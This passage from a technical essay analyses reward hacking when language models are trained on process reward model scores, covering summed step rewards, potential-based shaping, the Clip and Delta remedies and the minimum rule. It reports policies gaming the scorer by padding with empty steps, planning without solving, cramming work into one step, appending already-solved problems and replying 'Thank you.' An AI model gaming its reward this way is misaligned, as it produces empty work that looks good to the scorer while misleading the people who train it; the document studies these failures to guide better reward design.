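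This scorer outputs a probability, so the lowest score even a very bad step can get is close to zero. This is a design choice. Cheng and colleagues' scorer, for example, instead gives negative scores to steps it rates as incorrect.

Gao and colleagues conclude that their scorer "cannot effectively classify meaningless repetition as poor". The headings support this, but the scorer classified all three late steps as poor with a cutoff of 0.5.

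In the test with the baseball card solution, the researchers tried copying a step and also tried adding lines such as "Step done." and "Step end." after the answer. With enough added steps of either kind, the return rose far above that of the original. However, they report only the total, which rises whenever an added step scores above zero. The original has three steps, so its return could be at most 8 with the weights from the training runs. A hundred added lines at 0.15 each would add another 15, even though the scorer had rated every one of them as poor.

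## Adding the scores up: why empty steps multiply

When every step scores above zero, an extra step raises the total reward unless it loses reward elsewhere, for example by lowering the chance of a correct answer. In Gao and colleagues' runs, six headings at 0.98 each add up to 5.88, more than the 5 for a correct answer. Even late steps at 0.12 each total more than 5 once there are 42 of them. Gao and colleagues note that the return has no upper limit, so a policy can always increase it by writing more.

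The incentive is most direct at the end of a step, where the policy writes either the token that ends the reply or another "Step". The return for writing "Step" includes the scores of all the steps that follow, while ending the reply earns no further step scores.

Subtracting a baseline does not remove this incentive. Suppose four solutions to one question reach the same answer and contain 5, 5, 10 and 20 headings, each scoring 0.98. The longest earns 19.6 from its steps while the other three average 6.5, so its advantage is about 13. The two shortest each have an advantage of about −6.5. Training makes the long solution more likely and the short ones less likely. As solutions get longer in later batches, the baseline rises, so a solution has to be even longer to beat it.

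The same thing happens outside mathematics. *What Broke & Why* describes agents that earned a separate reward for each action on a web page, and kept filling in fields but never submitted the form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by language models, warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favor longer runs or a delayed ending. Training also collapsed under the sum rule in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, repeats their conclusion that summing is a primary cause of this kind of reward hacking.

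### Where the scale has its zero

In a task with a fixed number of steps, the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Subtracting a constant c from every score lowers every return by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. A language model, however, chooses how many steps to write. For a solution with n steps, the new total is

(r₁ − c) + (r₂ − c) + … + (rₙ − c) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) − cn

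The last term is a charge for length. Whether another step pays now depends on whether its score is above or below c.

With c at 0.5, a late step that scored 0.12 gets a reward of −0.38, so the policy gets a higher total by leaving it out. A heading that scored 0.98 still gets 0.48, so adding more headings still raises the total. In the sequence example, if the scores fell evenly between the steps shown, they would not drop below 0.5 until about step 150.

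Subtracting 1 from each step's score would make every score zero or negative, so an extra step could never raise the total. It would also penalize useful steps. The sound solution to Beth's cookie problem would lose 0.10 over its three steps, while the same work written as one step scoring 0.97 would lose only 0.03.

This may also explain why normalizing the scores delayed the collapse in Gao and colleagues' experiment but didn't prevent it. Standard normalization subtracts the average score and divides by the spread, so an average step scores zero. Any step that scores above average still adds to the total reward, and the headings probably scored above average.

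When researchers rank finished solutions by the product of their step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, each extra step with a score below 1 lowers the product, so the problem does not arise in the same way. A scorer can therefore do well in a ranking test and still reward padding when a training program adds up its scores.

### Paying for the same forecast repeatedly

Moving the zero treats only a symptom of the underlying mistake, which is using a value estimate as a reward. A reward scores what has just happened, while a value is a forecast of all the reward still to come. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confusing reward with value" first among practical pitfalls.

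Suppose the chance of eventual success is 0.6 and stays there through ten empty steps. If the reward for each step is the chance of success after that step, the ten rewards add up to 10 × 0.6 = 6. This total counts the same predicted success ten times, although that success is worth at most 1 before any weighting. If the reward is instead the change in the chance, each step receives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the total is 0.

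Now suppose another policy writes two useful steps that raise the chance from 0.6 to 0.8 and then to 1. If the program adds up the chances, this solution scores 1.8, far less than the 6 for ten empty steps. If it adds up the changes, this solution scores 0.4 and the empty steps score 0. The two methods rank the solutions in opposite orders, even though they use the same forecasts.

Hard labels increase the excess reward. When the chance of success is 0.6, more than 99.9% of hard labels from eight attempts are positive, so a scorer that matched them would give the ten empty steps almost 10 in total.

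### Rewards that cancel

Rewarding changes is an old idea in reinforcement learning, where researchers often add small rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, a method called reward shaping. In a classic failure from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

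Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short row of positions. Every move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal gains 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1. With no time limit, going back and forth eventually scores more than reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each move away, a round trip loses 2, as it did before the bonus.

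Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general rule. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. It can be any number, but an estimate of how promising the state is works well. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 1, as is usual for language models, F is just the change in potential. Let s₀ be the question alone and sₖ the text after k steps. The extra rewards for the whole solution are

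[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In this telescoping sum, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If every finished reply has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the question. Shaping then changes the return of every solution to that question by the same amount, whatever its length, so it doesn't change which solution is best.

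The same reasoning applies from any intermediate state s. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action there by Φ(s), which does not depend on the action, so the best next action stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that other added rewards can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

The zero of the scale no longer matters either. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows that raising the whole potential by c lowers the total of every run that reaches an end state by c, regardless of its length. Under the sum rule, the same shift would change the total by c for every step.

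Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, states the undiscounted rule as a requirement that the extra rewards around any loop add up to zero. A language model never returns to exactly the same text, since each step makes the text longer. But a run of headings that leaves the chance of success unchanged is effectively a loop, because the policy ends up no closer to the answer.

The guarantee depends on the potential of the finished reply. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward model's score for the reasoning so far as the potential, and counts the question alone as zero. The step rewards therefore add up to the score of the final response. Extra steps cannot accumulate reward, but a finished reply that the reward model overrates still gains.

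Leaving the best policy unchanged doesn't mean training will find it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* points out that PPO learns from the rewards of single steps and short stretches as well as from whole runs. In one example, an agent crosses a grid containing lava, and the potential rises as the agent nears the goal. Halfway there, stepping into the lava earns about +0.5, because it ends the run and resets a negative potential to zero, while the best step towards the goal earns only about +0.12. Stepping into the lava is never the best choice over a whole run, but the paper predicts more deaths early in training.

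### Rewards for progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Rewarding Progress*. They reward a step based on how much it changes the chance of reaching a correct answer. They estimate that chance by having another model, which they call the prover, complete the solution from before and after the step. A step that restates the question barely changes the prover's chance of success, so it earns roughly zero reward.

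In their update, the weight on a step is

Q(k) + α [ P(k) − P(k − 1) ]

where Q(k) is the policy's own chance of success after step k, and P(k) is the prover's. The update does not add the prover's later changes to this weight. If it did, they would telescope, and apart from an amount fixed before the step, only the final outcome would remain. By keeping the changes separate, Setlur and colleagues can reward a good step even in a solution that later fails.

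If the prover is the policy itself, the extra term adds nothing, because ordinary training already compares the chance of success after a step with the chance before it. A very weak prover fails after almost any step and a very strong one succeeds after almost any step, so neither's success rate distinguishes good steps from bad ones. A prover of intermediate strength can help even if it is weaker than the policy.

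Simply rewarding changes in the scores from Gao and colleagues' scorer might not have worked well. If a step raises the chance of success on one try from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance of a positive hard label rises only from 0.996 to 0.9999. A useful step and an empty one would receive almost the same reward.

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Adding progress rewards to outcome rewards raised accuracy by more than 7% and made training about six times as sample-efficient. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models.

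Setlur and colleagues also tried replacing the change, P(k) − P(k − 1), with the probability P(k) itself. The policy then learned to open its reply to every question with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This opening earned a positive reward, and the policy did not go on to learn better solutions. They saw similar results in several runs. In the four replies they print, a formula or some reasoning follows the opening, but only one final answer is right. One of the wrong replies says there are 104,005 ways to choose a committee of 4 from 25 people, but the correct number is 12,650.

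This is good evidence that value estimates can lead a policy to produce empty steps even when the update does not sum those estimates. Every printed reply had the empty opening, but it did not multiply into hundreds of steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a model rewarded for sounding confident begins every answer with "Absolutely!"

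Setlur and colleagues also give a reason not to penalize every empty step. A model may need trivial or repetitive steps on the way to an answer. A reward for progress gives such steps about zero, so the model can use them without gaining reward.

### Corrections for length

A simpler response is to keep the scores and correct for length. Gao and colleagues tested two such corrections on the baseball card solution, which reaches the right answer. A length penalty subtracts an amount from each step's score. Length normalization divides each score by the number of steps, so the return includes the average score.

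They padded the solution in three ways and checked whether each rule gave the padded version a higher return than the original.

| Padding | Rules that preferred the padded version |
|---|---|
| Nonsense steps at the end, such as "Step done." | Plain sum, length penalty |
| Copies of a middle step | Plain sum, length penalty |
| Copies of the last sentence, "The answer is: 110" | Length normalization and length penalty, after enough copies |

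The length penalty failed in all three tests. If it subtracts the same amount from every step, any step that scores above that amount still raises the total. Gao and colleagues describe the penalty as constant, but their formula multiplies it by the step's position, so the tenth step loses ten times as much as the first. Under that formula, adding empty steps must eventually lower the total, although a small penalty could allow many of them first.

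Length normalization resisted the first two kinds of padding. Averaging removes the reward for length itself, but adding a step that scores above the current average still raises the average. Repeating a correct final answer could plausibly have this effect. In *ScalePRM*, the number of steps rose during training even though the reward used an average.

*rePIRL* (2026) also averages step rewards to limit reward hacking, but does so when it updates its process reward model, which it trains alongside the policy.

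### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two other remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

r′ₖ = min(rₖ − η, 0)

Steps earn zero above the threshold and a negative score below it, so an extra step can never raise the return through its own score. The researchers do not give the threshold they used.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one. For a solution with K steps,

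r′ₖ = rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1

r′ₖ = rₖ for k = K − 1

r′ₖ = 0 for k = K

The last step gets no step reward because the success reward already covers it.

The table applies both rules to six of the scores from the sequence example, as if they made up a complete solution. The threshold of 0.5 is illustrative.

| Step | Score | Score minus 0.5 | Clip | Delta | Delta, summed from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
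| 1 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.12 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.13 | −0.37 | −0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.36 | 0.36 | −1.05 | 0.98 | |

Subtracting 0.5 from each step's score leaves a small positive total, because the headings' positive scores outweigh the late steps' negative ones. Clip makes the total negative. Under Delta, the total is 0.98, the score of the first step, and adding another hundred steps in the middle would not change it.

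The last column shows a pattern that holds in general. For any step before the last, the Delta rewards from that step on are

(rₖ − rₖ₊₁) + (rₖ₊₁ − rₖ₊₂) + … + (r_K₋₂ − r_K₋₁) + r_K₋₁ = rₖ

Every score after rₖ cancels, so nothing written after step k can change the step-score part of its return. With the success reward added, the return is αrₖ + wC for each step k before the last, and wC for the last step. With the weights from the training runs, the return for a whole solution is at most 6.

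Delta is not potential-based shaping, although both sums telescope. Under shaping, with the potential of finished replies set to zero, the extra return from step k onward is −Φ(sₖ₋₁). The text before step k fixes this amount, so it cannot favor one version of the step over another. Under Delta, the extra return is the score of step k itself, which depends on what the policy writes there. Delta subtracts the later score from the earlier one, so the largest reward in the table goes to the step just before the scores collapse. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) is therefore wrong to describe Delta as emphasizing incremental progress.

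Delta therefore no longer rewards length, but it still rewards bland steps. "Understand pattern." scores 0.98, as before, while a real attempt at a formula might score 0.85 because it could be wrong. The success reward can outweigh that difference. If it has a weight of 5, the attempt earns more total reward when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 2.6 percentage points.

The Delta update, like the one that produced "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", weights a step by an estimate of eventual success plus the step's own score. Gao and colleagues report no such failure with Delta. Their heavier success reward may explain this, or the baseline in PPO may have subtracted most of the score that a bland step gets from the text before it. Neither group tested these explanations.

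Using Clip before Delta weakens the incentive further. The first three steps in the table would then have an extra return of 0, and so would any useful step that scores above the threshold. A bland step no longer gets a bonus for its high score, but it is still safer than a risky step, which may fall below the threshold.

### How much the remedies gained

Gao and colleagues trained the same small model with each remedy and measured its accuracy on MATH.

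| Reward used in training | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward alone | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Clip, Delta and the two combined all prevented the collapse to 11.16% that followed training on unmodified step scores, but they made little difference compared with leaving the step scores out. With greedy decoding on the 5,000 test problems, Delta produced 5 more correct answers than training without step scores, the combination produced 43 more, and Clip alone produced 14 fewer. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.65 points from the random selection of test problems. The combination's gain of 0.86 points is not much larger than that, and it comes from a single reported result for each reward.

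Ordinary training choices changed accuracy by similar amounts. When Gao and colleagues used the success reward alone and changed only the number of questions and samples in a batch, greedy accuracy ranged from 29.00% to 30.66%. The best of those runs scored almost the same as Delta.

Results from the other five models make a small benefit more believable. Adding both remedies to the success reward improved greedy accuracy on four of them, by 0.22 to 0.68 points, and lowered it by 0.42 points on Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct. Sampled accuracy rose on all five, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 tries improved less consistently. Adding the step scores left it unchanged for the small model and slightly lowered it for Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

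Step scores seem to have helped mostly by making a single attempt somewhat more likely to succeed. There is only weak evidence that they helped these models solve problems they otherwise could not.

### Why the KL penalty may not have stopped the repetition

The training runs already included a safeguard against strange text, the KL penalty, with a weight of 0.1. For one extra step with score r, the charge cancels the reward when

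0.1 × log(π / π₀) = r

or when the policy makes the step e^(r/0.1) times as likely as the original model does. For a heading at 0.98, that ratio is about 18,000. The policy could make the heading thousands of times likelier than the original model would and still come out ahead.

For a late step at 0.12, the ratio is only about 3.3, so the penalty should have been able to stop these steps if the original model gave them very low probabilities. Perhaps it did not, though this is an inference, since Gao and colleagues do not report the probabilities. The penalty compares the two models on the same preceding text, including all the earlier empty steps. Language models tend to continue patterns, so after a hundred lines that begin with "Step" and contain little else, another one might also be likely under the original model. The first few empty steps would then incur most of the penalty, and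 later ones would add little.

Variety among the late steps could also lower the penalty for diverging from the original model. If the policy spreads its probability over many odd words, no single word becomes very likely, and the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the original model can stay small. One could check this by running the original model on the printed solution and comparing the penalty for early and late steps.

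### Comments in computer programs

The same problem appeared in code generation, where a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores, can serve as an empty step. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, trained models to write programs and used a process reward model to score each line. They labeled lines much as Gao and colleagues labeled steps, but with up to 20 attempts and with software tests instead of a known answer. The labels were +1 and −1, so a bad line could lose reward.

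The policy could still inflate its total by writing extra lines with positive scores. To limit this, Dai and colleagues divided each score by the number of lines, which keeps the total between −1 and 1. They also weighted the step scores by only 0.25 for programs that failed the tests and 0.025 for programs that passed. Passing the tests earned a reward of 1, so a failed program could not match it by adding lines.

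Even with length normalization, the policy could exploit the scorer by writing excessive comments. A comment is easier to write than correct code and does not stop a later completion from passing the tests. A comment added to a good partial program therefore also gets a good label, and each one can raise the average score.

Dai and colleagues therefore gave comments a neutral label of 0, whereas Lightman and colleagues had counted their neutral label as positive. In an example from Dai and colleagues' paper, an introductory sentence before the program is labeled 0, and the trained scorer gives it −0.08. The working lines of code near the top score between 0.86 and 0.96.

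With length normalization, the neutral label only partly removes the incentive to write unnecessary comments, although the researchers say the incentive is gone. If a failed program has an average score of −0.2, doubling its length with comments scored 0 raises the average to −0.1. At a weight of 0.25, this adds 0.025 to the reward. The incentive is tiny and applies only to programs whose average is negative.

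When Dai and colleagues added line scores to the reward, accuracy rose on all three programming benchmarks for both models they trained. On HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, one model went from 73.8% to 76.0% and the other from 65.1% to 70.0%. The researchers do not report a run without the neutral label, so how much it contributed to the improvement is unknown. The label is also easier to apply to code than to mathematics. A program can recognize a comment from its syntax, but it cannot use syntax to distinguish "Establish formula." from a useful plan.

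## Taking the lowest score: why the reply then nearly vanishes

Clip, Delta and averaging all change the step rewards but still add them up. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum in PURE, a method they released in February 2025, described in a paper that April and presented at NeurIPS the same year. PURE scores a solution by its worst step, so padding no longer raised the score. The policy improved for more than 200 training steps before it began answering mathematics problems with "Thank you."

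### A solution is worth its worst step

Let w be the position of the lowest-scoring step in a solution with n steps. The return from step t onward is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w

Gₜ = 0 for t > w

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, because the earlier text led the policy to write it. Later steps cannot change the minimum, so they get zero.

Standard training software adds rewards together, so Cheng and colleagues rescale the step scores until their sum comes close to the minimum:

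r*ₖ = rₖ · exp(−rₖ/T) / [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T)]

The formula multiplies each step's score, rₖ, by a weight, and the weights in a solution add up to 1. Lower scores get more weight. The temperature T controls how much more, and as T approaches zero, the lowest-scoring step gets all the weight. The training runs used T = 0.1.

The table applies the rules to a real nine-step sample from the paper, leaving out the baseline and the KL penalty. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out.

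| Step | Score | Return, sum | Return, exact minimum | Return, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.01 |
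| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.01 |

Under the sum, the planning steps become more likely and every solution step becomes less likely, even step 4, which has a score of 0.90. Under the minimum, no step becomes more likely, which is also what happens when a success reward is used and the answer is wrong. Cheng and colleagues add that the first incorrect step gets the largest reduction. That is true in their illustration, where T = 1, but the training runs use T = 0.1, and at that setting the first five steps all get the same return.

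The approximation also lets padding raise the total somewhat. Suppose a solution has one step at 0.50 and the policy adds a hundred headings at 0.98. Each heading has less than a hundredth of the weak step's weight, but together they raise the total from 0.50 to about 0.72. The total can't exceed the highest score, however, and the same headings would barely change the total for a solution whose worst step scored −0.70.

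### The case for the minimum

The main argument for taking the lowest score is that the return cannot grow with length, because an extra step either leaves the minimum unchanged or lowers it. The long solution in Gao and colleagues' experiment had a return of 146.42. Under an exact minimum, its return would be at most 0.12, the score of its step "ready."

Taking the lowest score also suits chains of reasoning, since one false step can ruin a solution however good the others are. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) give this reason for using the rule with medical questions in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies the same principle to training a scorer.

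Cheng and colleagues also argue that training should aim at the lowest step score because researchers often rank finished solutions by that score when using a process reward model to choose among them. *SCAN* does this in its main experiments, but *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) calls the sum and the mean the typical choices.

The product of the scores is another common choice for ranking. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explained in a blog post, two months before the paper came out, why they decided against using it in training. Their scorer can give negative scores, so two bad steps with negative scores would have a positive product, and products shrink towards zero in long solutions.

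Success at ranking solutions is limited evidence that a scoring rule will work in training. Cheng and colleagues had their scorer choose among 1,024 sampled solutions per question, and it picked a correct one for 62.6% of MATH problems, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. But an ordinary model would almost never answer a mathematics question with "Thank you.", so the test could hardly show how the scorer would rank such a reply.

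### Runs on three models

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. Each training step used 64 problems, with eight solutions per problem. In the runs rewarded on step scores alone, the program checked final answers only for monitoring.

With the sum rule, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model averaged about 30 over five benchmarks, down from 39.5 at the start. *Logs of PURE*, the group's published training records, show that by step 300 of the same run the total step reward had risen while the share of correct answers approached zero.

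The minimum rule lasted until about step 270. The table gives the average accuracy of the best saved version of each model.

| Policy | Before training | Step scores, minimum rule | Success reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 |

All three models improved greatly over their original versions. The differences between the last two columns are too small to rank the methods, because two of the five benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, and one more correct answer on either raises the average by at least 0.5 points. But runs that used step scores learned faster, reaching the same accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems in about 30% of the training steps.

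The researchers saved a version every 50 steps of each run and reported these results from the best one. The policy learned without known answers, but choosing when to stop training still required them. At step 270, the reward from the scorer was still rising while correct answers fell sharply, so someone watching only the reward would not have noticed the problem.

Weak evidence suggests that a closer approximation to the minimum is not better. In runs on Qwen2.5-7B that also used some success rewards, the average benchmark score was 45.6 with T at 0.1 and 42.8 with T at either 0.01 or 1. But all five benchmark scores for T = 0.1 are identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for the run on step scores alone, so one of the two rows may be mislabeled.

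### Plans, single steps and empty replies

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which the policy exploited the step scores. Each has a different cause.

They call the first "only thinking, not solving". Their scorer gave planning steps higher scores than attempts at a solution, and the sum rule widened the gap, as in the nine-step sample. In their printed example, the problem is to compute 1/cos² 10° + 1/sin² 20° + 1/sin² 40°, which equals 12. The policy wrote seven steps with headings, in which it named suitable identities, such as cot x = tan(90° − x), and ended by recommending that the results be added. This plan has more content than "Establish formula.", but it also stops before substituting any numbers.

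The second failure, a whole solution in a single step, came from the baseline. In one version of the method, the program took the average reward per step in the other solutions and subtracted it once for every step. Suppose each solution in a group has a total reward of 0.8, and the other solutions have four steps each. The baseline is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 per step.

| Steps in the solution | Total reward minus baseline |
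|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

This is the length penalty that results from subtracting a constant from every score. The program split solutions into steps at blank lines, so the policy could avoid the penalty by not writing any. In the printed example, the policy calculates the length of a median in a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32 without using a blank line. It places two corners 32 apart that should be 34 apart, and gets √545 instead of 30. The scorer treated the whole solution as one step and could give it only one score, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps.

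*ScalePRM* reports the same collapse to one step from a similar calculation. Its program divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so a correct step in a five-step solution earned 0.2 and a correct single step earned 1. It then subtracted an average from each reward. Cheng and colleagues fixed their version by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum reply length instead of the actual length.

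The third failure ended every run that relied on step scores alone. The policy answered with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or no text at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scorer, whose rating of a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows. The minimum rule also contributes, because a single high score would count for very little under a sum.

### Why the empty reply wins

An honest solution gives the scorer many chances to produce a low number. Suppose that every step in a correct solution gets a score drawn at random between 0.8 and 1. The lowest of n such scores averages

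0.8 + 0.2 / (n + 1)

which is 0.90 for one step, 0.85 for three and 0.81 for nineteen. All nineteen steps may be sound, but the solution still earns less than one polite sentence at 0.97. (Scores within a real solution tend to rise and fall together, so the effect is probably smaller than this.)

Real mistakes matter more. On a problem that the policy usually gets wrong, most genuine attempts contain a step with a negative score, which becomes the score of the whole attempt. Any harmless sentence, such as "Thank you.", scores higher because it contains nothing that could be wrong. Writing the attempt as one long step would not help much, since the mistake would still be in it. A reply with no text may not receive a score at all. Its return would then be zero, which is still higher than the return of any solution with a step that the scorer rates as incorrect.

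The same reasoning may explain why this failure took ten times as long to appear as the collapse under the sum rule. Ordinary solutions already contain planning steps, so the sum rule could favor those steps from the first batch, but a policy has to produce "Thank you." by chance before training can reinforce it. This is an inference from the two rules, since Cheng and colleagues do not report how often such replies occurred early in training.

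The KL penalty was too weak to prevent it. Its weight was 0.001, a hundredth of the value that Gao and colleagues used. If the original model gave "Thank you." a probability of one in a billion, making it almost certain would add a penalty of 0.001 × ln(10⁹), or about 0.02. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty would be about 2.1, more than twice the reward the reply could get from a score near 1. A stronger penalty might have blocked this reply, but it would also have penalized useful changes more.

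### Four rules, the same replies

The table compares four aggregation rules on five invented replies to one problem. The honest solution has six steps, scoring 0.97, 0.96, 0.90, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.97.

| Reply | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution, six steps | 5.60 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| The same text as one step, scoring 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Honest solution plus 30 trivial steps at 0.99 | 35.30 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
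| Five headings (total 4.78), then 300 stray words at 0.15 | 49.78 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| "Thank you.", scoring 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Highest-scoring reply | Headings and stray words | Trivial steps | "Thank you." | "Thank you." |

None of the rules ranks the honest solution first. The sum and the average favor padding, while the product and the minimum favor replies with few steps that could score badly. The outcome under the product and the minimum also depends heavily on how the scorer handles "Thank you.", a short, unusual reply. If the scorer gave it 0.20, those two rules would choose the honest text written as one step, but the winner under the sum and the average would not change.

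Experiments support parts of this comparison. In *ScalePRM*, the policy trained on the average score added steps by splitting simple operations into many small ones. Fan and colleagues compared the average and the minimum using the same scorer, policy and medical exam questions. Under the average, the reward approached 1 while accuracy ended 0.9 percentage points below the original model's. Under the minimum, the reward settled at about 0.74 and accuracy rose by 8.5 points. They conclude that the average let the policy dilute weak steps with strong ones.

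### Whether the collapse is inevitable

Cheng and colleagues call reward hacking "inevitable" when the reward comes only from a process reward model. Adding rewards for correct answers on a tenth of the problems prevented it in their main runs. Reward hacking occurred in every run without these added rewards, but all of those runs used the same process reward model and policies from one model family. Later experiments without known answers had better results.

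Fan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of medical multiple-choice questions, using the minimum rule without an answer key. Average accuracy rose from 63.5% to 74.0%, and they report no collapse. Their reward also included what they call a format guard, which gives zero to any reply from which the program cannot extract an answer, such as "Thank you."

The guard doesn't require the correct answer. Cheng and colleagues used no format rewards, and this guard may be all that their method lacked. It has an obvious gap, because "Thank you. The answer is B." would pass. The policy apparently did not learn to write this, perhaps because the scorer gave unsupported answers low scores. Fan and colleagues did not test the minimum rule without the guard, so the guard's contribution is unknown.

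*ScalePRM* also trained a policy without known answers. The reward was its scorer's verdict on the whole solution, given after writing out a check of each step. The policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on the success reward. Format rules were necessary here too. Without them, the policy learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The scorer then gave the appended problem a perfect score, and accuracy on the original problem fell almost to zero.

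A third example changes both the scorer and the rule. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) trains a scorer to estimate h(t), the probability that step t makes the right answer unreachable, given that the earlier steps did not. The reward for the step is log(1 − h(t)). Adding these rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities 1 − h(t), so the total is the logarithm of the estimated chance that the final answer is right.

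In their runs without known answers, ordinary process reward models led to long, repetitive replies and falling accuracy, but the new scorer did not. Their policy averaged 48.5% over six benchmarks, against 42.2% for PURE in the same comparison. The product rule cannot fully explain this difference. Because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, an extra step can never raise the total, and an empty reply would still score well if the scorer rated it as safe. The difference probably comes from the scorer, or from training ending before the policy found such a reply.

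These results contradict the general form of the claim. Cheng and colleagues showed that collapse is likely when a scorer gives empty replies high scores, nothing else checks for an answer, and training continues long enough. Two of the three later successes added a check on the form of the reply, and none of the three shows that training could continue indefinitely. In June 2026, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* still described reward hacking as an open problem for training on step scores.

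### Solutions that go wrong and recover

Taking the minimum also has a weakness that affects honest solutions. *Step-GRPO*, a 2026 AAAI paper by Li, Wang and colleagues, argues that it may overemphasize detours. Suppose a policy makes a mistake in its second step, corrects it in the third and finishes correctly, with scores of 0.9, −0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. The returns are −0.6, −0.6, 0 and 0. A solution that made the same mistake and never corrected it would have the same return at the first step, provided no later step scored below −0.6. The step scores therefore don't reward the policy for correcting itself.

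When the scorer's lowest score is zero, a mistake can even have a higher return than the step that corrects it. If the mistake scores 0.1, for example, the first two steps each have a return of 0.1 and the correction has a return of 0.

Li and colleagues replaced the minimum step score with an average that gives more weight to early and high-scoring steps. Training with this average produced higher accuracy and shorter solutions than training with the minimum, the mean or the maximum. All of these runs also rewarded correct final answers and proper formatting. Accuracy under the minimum improved gradually and didn't collapse. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detours, so we can't tell whether they caused the difference.

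Their formula would also be risky without the other rewards. It divides the result by ln(n + e), where n is the number of steps, to discourage long solutions. A solution with one step scored 0.95 gets 0.72, while a solution with ten such steps gets 0.37. Without those other rewards, "Thank you." would beat an honest solution by more than it does when the lowest step score is used.

How much the objection about detours matters depends on how steps are labelled. Zhang, Shan and colleagues count a step as wrong only if the solution can no longer reach the right answer, so a mistake the policy can still fix may not score badly. During their training, phrases such as "let's check" became more common as accuracy rose. The objection applies fully to Cheng and colleagues' method, because their scorer learned from PRM800K, where people marked an incorrect step as negative even if a later step could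 have fixed it.

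## Whether a better scorer would have prevented it

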